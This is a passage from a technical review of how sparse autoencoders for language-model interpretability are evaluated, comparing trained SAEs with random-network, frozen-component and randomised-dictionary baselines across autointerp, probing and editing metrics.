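In a side experiment, the researchers tested autointerp itself by training SAEs on Pythia-1B with only two latents per activation dimension and four active latents per token. Explained variance and loss recovered were clearly worse than for the standard SAEs, but autointerp scores stayed close. Severe undertraining did lower the scores, slightly in the earliest layers and sharply in the deeper ones, when SAEs were trained on only a million tokens. Autointerp can thus detect some kinds of damage to an SAE, but it did not detect the large loss of reconstruction quality in the first test.

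### Latents for single tokens

The published examples suggest that the random networks do so well because their latents can fire on a particular string regardless of context, which makes them easy to describe. A latent from the step-0 network fires on "trainers" in text about a tennis club, running shoes and equipment for simulating patients. One from the fully re-randomised network fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. Another, deep in the same network, fires on "vegetables", and it scored 0.96 with a description that only names the word.

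Latents like these are easy to describe and to recognise from the description. Deep layers of a trained network contain harder cases. A latent from layer 28 of the trained Pythia-6.9B fires on parts of the name Procter & Gamble, and all five published examples concern the company. The latent has a clear subject, but the explaining model described it only as firing on short fragments of words, and the score was 0.71.

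A high score did not always mean a good description, either. One latent from a re-randomised network was described as firing on polite expressions of gratitude, but in all the published examples it fires on the fragment "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "parcourez". The explaining model may have seen the fragment in "merci beaucoup". The latent still scored 0.946, and it isn't clear how the judge's answers could be that accurate with such a description.

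### Entropy over tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that random networks gave rise to simpler latents, and looked for a number that would show it. They took the passages on which a latent fired most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. Dividing by the total gives each token t a share pₜ, and the entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A latent that fires on only one token has a single share of 1, so its entropy is 0. For a latent that fires equally on eight tokens, each share is 1/8 and the entropy is −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. If 90% of the activation is on one token and 10% is on another, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The published values seem to be on a compressed scale, because the control's latents fire on many different tokens but have a published entropy of only about 0.5.

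The table averages the published Pythia-6.9B latents by depth, with six latents behind each number.

| Network | AUROC, layers 0–8 | AUROC, layers 20–28 | Entropy, layers 0–8 | Entropy, layers 20–28 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Step-0 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
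| Control | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Only the trained network's entropy rises with depth, and this also holds in the full samples of 100 latents. In this small sample, the trained network also has lower autointerp scores than the random networks in the late layers. Averaging the scores over all layers hides this difference.

In the early layers, entropy doesn't distinguish the trained network from the random one. Many of the trained network's latents in these layers also fire on just one token each. One at layer 4 fires on "black" in *The Black Arrow*, the Black Panthers and blackjack, much as the random network's latent fires on "Stark".

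The control's latents fire on many different tokens for no reason that anyone can describe, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature. Heap and colleagues therefore plotted entropy against AUROC for each latent. In the random networks, latents that fired on more kinds of token were generally harder to describe. The trained network showed a weaker version of this trend, but some of its latents were high on both measures. For example, a latent at layer 16 fires on house numbers in European street addresses, with an entropy of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.96. To distinguish a 4 in a street address from other 4s, a latent has to depend on the surrounding words.

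Entropy can also make a latent look simpler than it is. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries for a trained one-layer model has more than a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. Such a latent would have an entropy near zero, although its activation depends on context. Entropy is best read as a count of the tokens a latent covers, which is only loosely related to abstractness. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary for similar reasons.

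### Why random activations can be sparse

An SAE can only do well on activations if a few directions can approximate each one. Heap and colleagues considered two possible reasons a random network would produce such activations. The input may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the random layers may add sparse structure themselves.

For a purely linear layer, preservation is easy to prove. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of feature directions plus a little noise,

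x = Dz + ε

where D and z hold the directions and their strengths, as before, and ε is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. A layer that multiplies x by a weight matrix W produces

x′ = Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The code z is unchanged. The directions are now the columns of WD, and the noise has covariance WΣWᵀ, but x′ is still a sparse combination of directions. For example, suppose there is no noise, the two feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and W has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). If only the second feature is active, with strength 5, then x = (0, 5) and x′ = (10, −5), which is 5 times the new direction (2, −1). The argument holds even if W is untrained, although a W that sent two features to nearly the same direction would make them hard to tell apart.

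Text is about as sparse as an input can be, because exactly one token from the vocabulary is present at each position. The network looks up that token's embedding, so in the notation above, D is the table of embeddings and z has a single non-zero entry. This holds even if the embeddings are random, as long as each token keeps the same one. An SAE can therefore find a direction for "trainers" in a network that has never been trained. The control removes this direction by giving the token a new vector at every occurrence. The embedding also remains part of the residual stream in later layers, because each layer adds its output to what is already there.

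Real layers are not linear, however, so Heap and colleagues used toy data to test the effect of nonlinearity. They generated 256-dimensional vectors from 512 known feature directions, with about five active at a time. SAEs recovered those directions almost perfectly when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. Heap and colleagues then passed the vectors through a random network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The original directions no longer served as ground truth for the network's outputs, so the researchers instead measured how sparse an SAE could be at a given explained variance. For comparison, they did the same with structureless Gaussian inputs of matching mean and variance.

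The structured vectors allowed much sparser codes than the Gaussian ones before passing through the random network, but the difference was small afterward. The network's outputs were fairly sparse whatever the input, which supports the idea that random layers add sparse structure. An experiment with word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, gave similar results, though it used only one random seed. The GloVe vectors allowed sparser codes than Gaussian vectors, but by a smaller margin than the toy data did, and they also became easier to code sparsely after passing through a random network.

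Heap and colleagues leave open which cause matters more, but preservation must account for much of the autointerp scores. A random layer might well turn noise into sparse activations, but a latent that tracked those activations would be unrelated to the text, so no description of the text could predict it. Added sparsity could therefore raise explained variance without raising autointerp scores. The main experiment doesn't test this directly, because its control passes noise through trained weights. A network with both random weights and fresh noise at the input would show how much sparsity random layers create on their own at full scale.

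### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues had found the same problem in 2023. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which destroys what the model learned but keeps each matrix's set of weights, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for these latents.

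The median autointerp score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the shuffled model having more single-token latents, which they defined as latents whose largest activation was on the same token in all twenty of their top passages. These latents were also more consistent in the shuffled model, firing on the same token even when they fired weakly, so they were trivial to predict. Among the remaining latents, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model did about as badly as individual neurons. The overall median was therefore misleading, and scoring the two groups separately showed the effect of training.

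Two other tests favoured the trained model outright. Human raters scored it higher, partly because their rubric gave points for sensible effects on the model's predictions, and the shuffled model got none of those points. The second test automated that criterion by having a language model read a latent's description and guess which tokens the latent makes more likely to come next. Half of the candidates were tokens that the latent strongly promotes and half were random. Median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained model's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 (chance) for the shuffled model's latents.

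This test depends on weights that come after the activations on which the SAE was trained. The SAE's training does not use those weights, so the structure of the text alone cannot produce a match between the text that activates a latent and the tokens the latent promotes. The shuffled model's random output weights almost guarantee its score, which therefore mainly confirms that the test gives low scores when it should. The trained model's score is more informative because it links the latents to computation that the model learned. This link is direct in a one-layer model, where a latent's effect on the output is close to linear. In a deeper network, later layers can transform that effect many times, so a comparable test would have to measure it by intervening on the latent.

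### Structure in the text and learned computation

The description "fires on the word vegetables" is true, since the random network's activations do follow a particular direction when that word appears, and an SAE can find it. The direction exists because the text contains the word and the network gives each word a consistent vector. Training did not create it, and no later layer has learned to use it.

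Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusion between versions of the paper. In the January 2025 version, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. In the ICLR 2026 conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they describe the usual metrics as "useful but insufficient proxies for mechanistic interpretability" and recommend that researchers routinely run random baselines. They also state that they do not claim SAEs fail to capture what training adds. The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because entropy did separate the deep layers of trained and random networks. Their latents therefore differ, but the average autointerp score did not reflect the difference.

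Other researchers reacted similarly. In the LessWrong thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter reported that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the results valid but partly a product of the autointerp pipeline. The commenter was not very surprised that SAEs learn features of the data.

This experiment gives good support to two of the four explanations for a tie: structure carries over from the input, and the metric misses a real difference. It gives little support to the claim that the trained network's features are arbitrary. But it does make a high autointerp score less informative for an SAE on a trained network, particularly in the early layers, where many latents are of a kind that a random network would also produce.

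It also weakens the argument that features are real because separately trained models have similar ones. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starting points and matched their SAE latents by how similarly they fired on the same text. The median correlation with the best match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons, which they took as evidence that the features were more than artefacts of the method. But two random networks would presumably both yield a latent for "vegetables", and those latents would match almost perfectly. Agreement between networks is better evidence of learning when the matched latents depend on context or also have similar effects on the output.

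In all of these experiments the SAE itself was fully trained, and only the network was random. Korznikov and colleagues did the reverse.

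## Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on fully trained language models but held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They reasoned that if the standard scores measure feature learning, an SAE that is free to learn should clearly beat these restricted versions. In the full tables, it clearly beat most of them, although the gap is small in the headline figures. The restricted SAE that came closest to matching the unrestricted one also had the most freedom to learn.

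### The three baselines

Two of the baselines hold one component completely fixed, and the third only limits its movement:

- The frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random start. Training still adjusts the encoder, so the SAE can learn when each latent should fire.
- The frozen encoder keeps every encoder row at its random start. Training adjusts the decoder directions and the thresholds above which latents fire.
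- The soft-frozen decoder lets each decoder direction move a limited distance. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction whose cosine with its starting direction has fallen below 0.8. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The encoder trains freely.

Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions either uniformly or with a covariance matched to that of the model's real activations, estimated from 100,000 tokens. Covariance-matched draws favour the directions in which the activations vary most, so they already contain some information about the network. The main results use whichever method worked better for each baseline, which was covariance-matched for the frozen decoder and uniform for the other two.

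Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens of web text, using residual stream activations from Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 or 19 (of 26) or from Meta's Llama-3-8B at layer 16 (of 32). The detailed tables cover two designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, at an L0 of 160 with three random seeds each. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of tokens instead of a fixed number per token. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

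### The scores of each baseline

The table shows the average scores of the BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma. "Editing" is the RAVEL disentanglement score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing (k = 1) | Probing (k = 5) | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
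| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The headline baseline scores for probing and editing come from different decoders. The covariance-matched frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.554 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but 0.659 on probing, where the trained SAE scored 0.721.

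Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines. Two designs, five baseline variants and three model layers give 30 comparisons per metric. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing with one latent and in 20 on editing. If the trained SAEs had no real advantage, about three of the 60 tests on probing and editing would have been significant by chance, but 41 were.

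The other 19 comparisons are weak evidence of equality, because tests with only three seeds can't detect small differences. The covariance-matched frozen decoder trailed by 0.029 on probing at layer 12, but scores varied so much between seeds that a gap had to be about 0.04 to be significant. The tests also left out probing with five latents, where some gaps were wider. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.723 there against 0.849, a difference that is significant at the 1% level when the same test is run on the published means and standard deviations.

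The baseline with a soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse on editing, and was significantly worse on probing in only two of six comparisons. The baselines with a completely frozen component were significantly worse in 20 of 24 comparisons on editing and 19 of 24 on probing. Most of the evidence for a tie therefore comes from the soft-frozen baseline, whose encoder and decoder were both trained.

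Autointerp fits this pattern too. In a single run, Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents per SAE by asking GPT-4o-mini whether a latent's description applied to each of 100 passages. The latent fired on half of the passages, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the abstract and the main text differ), and the trained one scored 0.90. But autointerp depends only on the encoder, which was fully trained in the soft-frozen SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

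That 30% still needs explaining. For example, the judge could recognise one of the frozen encoder's latents from a description about words for kindness and other positive traits. Each random encoder row computes a randomly weighted sum of the activation vector's entries, and its latent fires when that sum is unusually high. Because the language model is trained, texts on similar subjects have similar activation vectors, so some of these sums will be highest on texts about one subject. On probing, the uniform frozen encoder scores 0.638, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from single entries of Gemma's residual stream, so its best latents may be no better at isolating a concept than those entries are.

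### Editing scores with little room to differ

At layer 19 of Gemma, all twelve SAEs in the tables scored between 0.491 and 0.512 on editing. On Llama, the range was 0.482 to 0.533. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, so even the fully trained SAEs did barely better than no edit.

On Llama, the editing score barely distinguished one failed SAE from a trained one. The JumpReLU SAE with a covariance-matched frozen decoder had an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, the same as guessing. Training had apparently collapsed, leaving latents that carried no usable information. This SAE still scored 0.485 on editing, only 0.042 below the trained SAE's 0.527.

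One possible reason is that earlier layers have already copied the relevant facts about the subject to later tokens. Changing the activation vector at "Paris" would then have little effect on the answer, and every edit would score about 0.5, whatever the dictionary contains.

Layer 12 of Gemma is more informative because scores there ranged from 0.400 to 0.739. At this layer, all eight baselines with a completely frozen component were significantly worse than the trained SAE, and both soft-frozen baselines tied with it. Korznikov and colleagues describe the frozen decoder's editing performance as surprisingly good, but the covariance-matched version scored 0.054 above 0.5, about a quarter of the trained SAE's margin of 0.220.

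### Reconstruction from a fixed random decoder

A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions still explained 43% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder learns to choose a good combination for each input from a very large number of random directions.

A rough calculation that is not in their paper supports it. Take an activation vector x, measured from the average activation, and let cⱼ be its cosine with random direction j. Suppose a fixed rule activates the 160 latents with the largest cosines, each in proportion to cⱼ. The chosen directions reinforce one another along x, while their remaining parts point in unrelated directions and add noise. With the best overall scaling, the rule achieves

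explained variance = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of cⱼ² over the chosen latents.

In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between x and a random direction is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. But among 73,728 random directions, the 160 that align best with x have an average squared cosine of about 0.0043. That makes S about 0.69 and the explained variance 0.41, close to the 0.43 that Korznikov and colleagues measured. For Llama, with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 latents, the same calculation gives an explained variance of 0.30, and the BatchTopK measurement was 0.27.

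This rule uses no information about the network's features, or even about which activation vectors are common. Explained variance on Gemma therefore has a floor of about 0.4 at this dictionary size and L0, and scores should be compared with that floor rather than with zero. The trained SAE scores 0.85 and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.79. Both are far above the floor, so selection from fixed random directions does not account for the soft-frozen decoder's score.

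### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues designed the soft-frozen decoder after watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting directions. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82, and most decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or higher with their starting directions. They call this lazy training, a term from neural network theory for cases where the loss falls substantially while the weights barely change.

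On this hypothesis, an SAE gets most of its performance from small adjustments to random directions and never finds the network's features. The soft-frozen decoder allows only small adjustments throughout training. If an SAE with this decoder performs as well as an ordinary one, the score doesn't require large changes of direction.

They add a mathematical argument that the soft-frozen decoder cannot find features. Every latent has to stay within a cone around its starting direction. On the unit sphere, this cone marks out a region called a spherical cap. For a random starting direction, the probability that a given feature direction falls inside the cap is at most

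exp(−nτ²/2)

where n is the number of dimensions and τ the minimum cosine. With n = 2,304 and τ = 0.8, this is about 6 × 10⁻³²¹. Even with 73,728 latents, the probability that any of them can point exactly along the feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the SAE must score well by combining nearly random directions, without having learned meaningful ones.

The bound is correct, but it only rules out exact alignment. With a minimum cosine of 0.8, a latent can still have a large component along a feature.

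### How far a soft-frozen latent can turn

The geometry below is again not from the paper. Suppose a latent starts along the direction w, and an unrelated feature g is perpendicular to it. Training may then turn the latent to

d = 0.8w + 0.6g

This vector has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with its starting direction, so the restriction permits it. Its cosine with the feature is 0.6, about thirty times the typical chance value of 0.02. In general, a latent held at cosine τ to its starting direction can reach a cosine of √(1 − τ²) with a feature perpendicular to that direction, which is 0.44 for τ = 0.9 and 0.31 for τ = 0.95.

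Korznikov and colleagues tested those tighter limits on the BatchTopK SAE at layer 12. The table's second column gives the calculated maximum, and its last row is the uniform frozen decoder, which cannot turn.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Possible cosine with an unrelated feature | Explained variance | Probing (k = 1) | Editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
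| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues compared only the limits from 0.80 to 0.95. Editing and probing scores changed little over that range, which they took as evidence that these metrics are insensitive to learned directions. The last row shows a larger change for editing. Loosening the limit from a cosine of 1 to 0.95 raised the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, three quarters of the way to the fully trained SAE's score. It also closed about 60% of the gap in explained variance. The editing score should not have risen so much if editing were insensitive to what the decoder learns. More likely, the decoder can learn a good deal even when its directions turn only slightly.

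On probing, by contrast, the uniform frozen decoder scored slightly higher than all three soft-frozen versions, so turning the decoder directions brought no benefit. This is not surprising, because probing does not use the decoder.

Several latents can also combine to write a feature more accurately than any one of them. If r latents with unrelated starting directions all turn towards g as far as a minimum cosine of 0.8 allows, their sum contains 0.6r of the feature, while the random parts grow only to about 0.8√r. The cosine between the sum and the feature is then

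0.6r / √(0.36r² + 0.64r)

which is 0.83 for four latents and 0.92 for ten. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, ten latents still reach 0.72. RAVEL's fitted mask can select such a group and copy all its values together.

Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the objection that SAEs may represent features by groups of latents. They reply that researchers label, steer and edit individual latents, so a dictionary whose latents work only in groups would undermine the main uses of SAEs. This criticism is fair, and it may well apply to the soft-frozen SAE, which matched the trained SAE on editing but did worse on probing with one latent. Even then, the soft-frozen SAE would have learned about the network's features, and its high editing score would not show that random directions are enough.

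The calculation shows only what soft-frozen latents can do. During training, their directions might have turned towards something that reduces the reconstruction error without matching any feature. Researchers could check by subtracting each latent's starting direction from its final one and comparing the remainders with the directions of an ordinary SAE. If both SAEs learned the same structure, many of the remainders should match those directions.

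### A change of conclusion

Korznikov and colleagues concluded in an earlier abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary posted with it described the baselines as having key components that were "randomly initialized and never trained". This description is true of the frozen encoder and the frozen decoder, but not of the soft-frozen decoder, which had the best editing score.

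In the revised abstract, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Korznikov and colleagues conclude instead that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They now call their findings a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They kept the abstract's three pairs of language-model scores but narrowed its claim about a separate synthetic experiment from SAEs in general to three of the four designs tested.

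The language-model results support the weaker conclusion better than the stronger one. A score of 0.88 on autointerp or 0.69 on probing does not show that a dictionary is good if SAEs with random or nearly random decoder directions can reach the same score. This holds whether or not the trained SAE found real features. The stronger conclusion would require evidence that the trained SAE's own directions are poor, which the comparison with frozen baselines does not provide.

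Korznikov and colleagues also provide a checklist for anyone who proposes a new SAE design and relies on standard metrics to show that it learns features:

- Train all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using covariance-matched directions for the frozen decoder and uniform ones for the others.
- Score them on every metric that supports the claim.
- Repeat with several seeds where possible.
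- Report the gap on each metric separately, without reducing the results to a single pass or fail.

The last item would have prevented much of the confusion over the headline pairs. Adding a fully untrained SAE would strengthen the checklist by giving a floor for every metric. The collapsed dictionary accidentally provided such a floor for editing on Llama. The soft-frozen decoder cannot serve as that floor, because a new design that only ties with it might still have learned a great deal.

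### Agreement between seeds

A more direct way to test whether an SAE's latents are arbitrary is to train it again from a different random start and compare the two dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. Because latents have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to match the two SAEs' latents one-to-one in the way that maximized the average cosine similarity. They ran the matching once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

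SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their latents, and SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the others. Larger dictionaries and higher L0 reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Many unshared latents were still easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer, often non-English words. Shared latents scored higher on average, but a latent with a good autointerp score may still not appear in another SAE.

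Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. This is a reasonable reading of the 70% of latents that are unmatched, but the 30% that are matched are far more than chance would produce. Paulo and Belrose do not calculate the chance level, but the spherical-cap bound limits how high it can be. For uniformly random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the probability that a given latent has a cosine of 0.7 or more with any of 131,072 others is below 10⁻⁴³⁰. This exaggerates the contrast, because real activations do not use all dimensions equally, but even in a space of only 100 dimensions the probability would be at most about three in a million.

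Something in the activations led two independent training runs to the same directions, so the shared latents are not arbitrary. As with the "vegetables" latents of random networks, the cause may be structure in the text rather than something the network computes.

The overlap between seeds is also evidence against lazy training as an explanation of finished SAEs. If two latents from different seeds start in unrelated directions and turn towards the same feature as far as the soft-frozen limit allows, each has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Their cosine with each other is then only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 in Paulo and Belrose's criterion. Latents normally have to turn much further from their starting directions to reach 0.7. Two soft-frozen SAEs should therefore share almost no latents by this criterion, even though they match trained SAEs on editing. Seed overlap could thus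 distinguish soft-frozen SAEs from trained ones, which the standard scores do not.

Lazy training may still describe the early part of a run. Korznikov and colleagues' observations at 5% and 10% of training correspond to 25 and 50 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on similar amounts of data, for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK, only 2% of latents closely matched those of the larger run after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the full-data result at 5 million tokens, and probing accuracy was sometimes higher than with the full data. The comparison is between amounts of data, so it does not isolate the effect of the seed, but it suggests that the usual scores level off long before the dictionary stabilizes.

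The latents that fail to reappear are not simply noise, either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and counted how often each latent's decoder direction reappeared with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, far higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model was different, the dictionaries were smaller and the comparison ignored the encoder. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

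Stable latents contributed much more to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than unstable ones did. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of each kind and measured the damage. Because unstable latents fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable one, and the damage was still much smaller. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable latents, which more often mentioned phrases and grammatical roles.

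The unstable latents did not reappear individually, but as a group they occupied much the same subspace in every SAE. This subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents occupied. This would happen if training found a subspace that matters but could divide it into directions in several equally good ways, as in the earlier example of two features that are always active together. The individual directions of these latents may therefore be arbitrary, even though the subspace they occupy is not.

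### Untrained directions and neurons

Other comparisons use baselines with no trained parts. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP, a model that relates images to text, with SAEs of the same shape and entirely random weights. They judged by eye the images that activated rarely firing latents, and did not measure the size of the difference. Some trained latents at two of the four layers represented clearer concepts, but many at the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random latents was not always sharp.

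The LessWrong post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes an early autointerp experiment on between 40 and 150 directions per method. A learned dictionary scored higher than the alternatives, which included a random matrix and the model's own neurons. Here the random matrix itself determined when each unit fired, so no trained encoder could raise its score.

Neurons are a useful comparison because the network fixes their directions, whatever the seed of an SAE, so they cannot be arbitrary in the way a latent might be. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, written for the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge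 model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternatives were random text.

The 95% figure does not by itself show that neurons are special, since SAEs on random networks also have latents that a judge can predict well. Tigges and colleagues' analysis of what neurons do within the network includes random-direction baselines, which test whether neurons differ from other directions. A random direction mixes many neurons but draws on the same trained activations. If random directions had roles as few and as easy to describe as those of single neurons, the result would be due to the trained network as a whole rather than its division into neurons. A clear advantage for neurons would be evidence that those particular directions have a special role in the network.

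If neurons are good units, they can also serve as a reference for learned dictionaries. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) makes this comparison for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. The paper argues that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise". Such latents would not be arbitrary, but they would add little to what researchers could read from the network directly. In the paper's experiments, neurons matched or beat learned dictionaries on sparse probing when only the strongest activations counted. The dictionaries were better at detecting very specific patterns, such as particular pairs of adjacent words.

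## Testing the metrics on dictionaries of known quality

Researchers can test a metric without knowing a language model's true features, as long as they know which of two dictionaries is better. The simplest way to be sure is to damage a dictionary on purpose, as Chanin did with a public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin also measured how much each score varies between repeated runs and how it changes while an SAE trains. These tests help identify which of the frozen baselines' ties come from the metric.

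### Damaged dictionaries

The SAE has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 124.7. Chanin made two damaged versions of it, one with the shuffled decoder described earlier and one with random encoder rows and random decoder directions. In the random version, a latent fires whenever its value passes a single threshold, which Chanin tuned on 20,000 tokens to bring L0 to 124.5. The threshold is the only part of the random dictionary that depends on data. Matching L0 matters because a dictionary with more active latents gives a probe or an edit more latents to use.

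The shuffle did not change the scores for ordinary probing, autointerp or sae-probes, the larger probing suite, where the score stayed at 0.881. The random dictionary, however, scored lower than the original on all six metrics.

| Metric | Original SAE | Random SAE, same L0 | Random as a share of original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing (k = 5) | 0.858 | 0.744 | 87% |
| sae-probes (k = 5) | 0.881 | 0.745 | 85% |
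| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.694 | 88% |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.291 | 42% |
| SCR (N = 10) | 0.208 | −0.002 | 0% |
| TPP (N = 10) | 0.046 | 0.002 | 4% |

To save computing time, Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than SAEBench normally does, so these numbers are comparable with each other but not with scores from the full suite. The drop in TPP is barely larger than its noise, but the other five drops are clear, so probing and autointerp do respond to learning in the encoder.

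Shuffling the decoder lowered RAVEL's score to 0.290. The reconstruction error was not added back, so the shuffle damaged the whole activation vector as well as the edit, and either could have caused the drop. SCR gives clearer evidence that the decoder directions matter to an edit, because its score fell to zero even with the error added back. Running RAVEL on a shuffled decoder with the error added back would show whether damage to the edit alone lowers its score.

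### Floors and rescaling

A dictionary with no learned content scores 0.744 on probing, high enough that Chanin warns a casual reader might take it for a weak but meaningful SAE. As with the frozen encoders, the language model itself is trained, so the values of a few of the 16,000 random projections will differ noticeably between texts about nurses and texts about dentists, for example. The evaluator then uses labels to pick the best five projections and fits a classifier to them.

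A score is easier to read after rescaling, with the floor at 0 and a reference SAE at 1:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (reference − floor)

The random dictionary's raw probing score is 87% of the original's, but its rescaled score is (0.744 − 0.744) / (0.858 − 0.744) = 0. An SAE that scored 0.80 would have 93% of the original's raw score but a rescaled score of only 0.056 / 0.114 = 0.49.

For autointerp, the floor of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge could get on SAEBench's test by always answering "does not fire", so descriptions of random latents seem to have given the judge almost no usable information. The scores of the random and original dictionaries differ by only 0.096, so an error of 0.01 in a score moves the rescaled value by about ten percentage points.

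A floor measured for one SAE does not apply to another. With five latents, Korznikov and colleagues' uniform frozen encoder for BatchTopK scored 0.731 at layer 12 of Gemma, 0.812 at layer 19 and 0.798 on Llama. A probing score of 0.81 on Gemma would be well above the floor at layer 12 but about equal to it at layer 19. The floor also depends on the choice of concepts, because some are easier than others to detect from any projection.

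A wider dictionary should also raise the floor, because it offers more random latents to search. If the latents were independent and their differences between classes followed a normal distribution, the best of 16,384 would lie about 4.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 73,728 about 4.3. That is a small increase for a dictionary more than four times as wide, but small increases matter when SAE scores differ by 0.03. A practical way to account for width is to build a random dictionary of the same width and L0 for every SAE and score it on the same tasks.

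The floor for RAVEL could be either the random dictionary's score, 0.291, or the score for leaving a perfect reconstruction unedited, about 0.5. With a floor of 0.5, Korznikov and colleagues' covariance-matched frozen decoder covered about a quarter of the distance from the floor to the trained SAE's score. With a floor of 0.291, it would have covered 61%. The higher floor is better for judging edits, because a dictionary should not get credit for merely leaving the model intact.

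### Differences too small to trust

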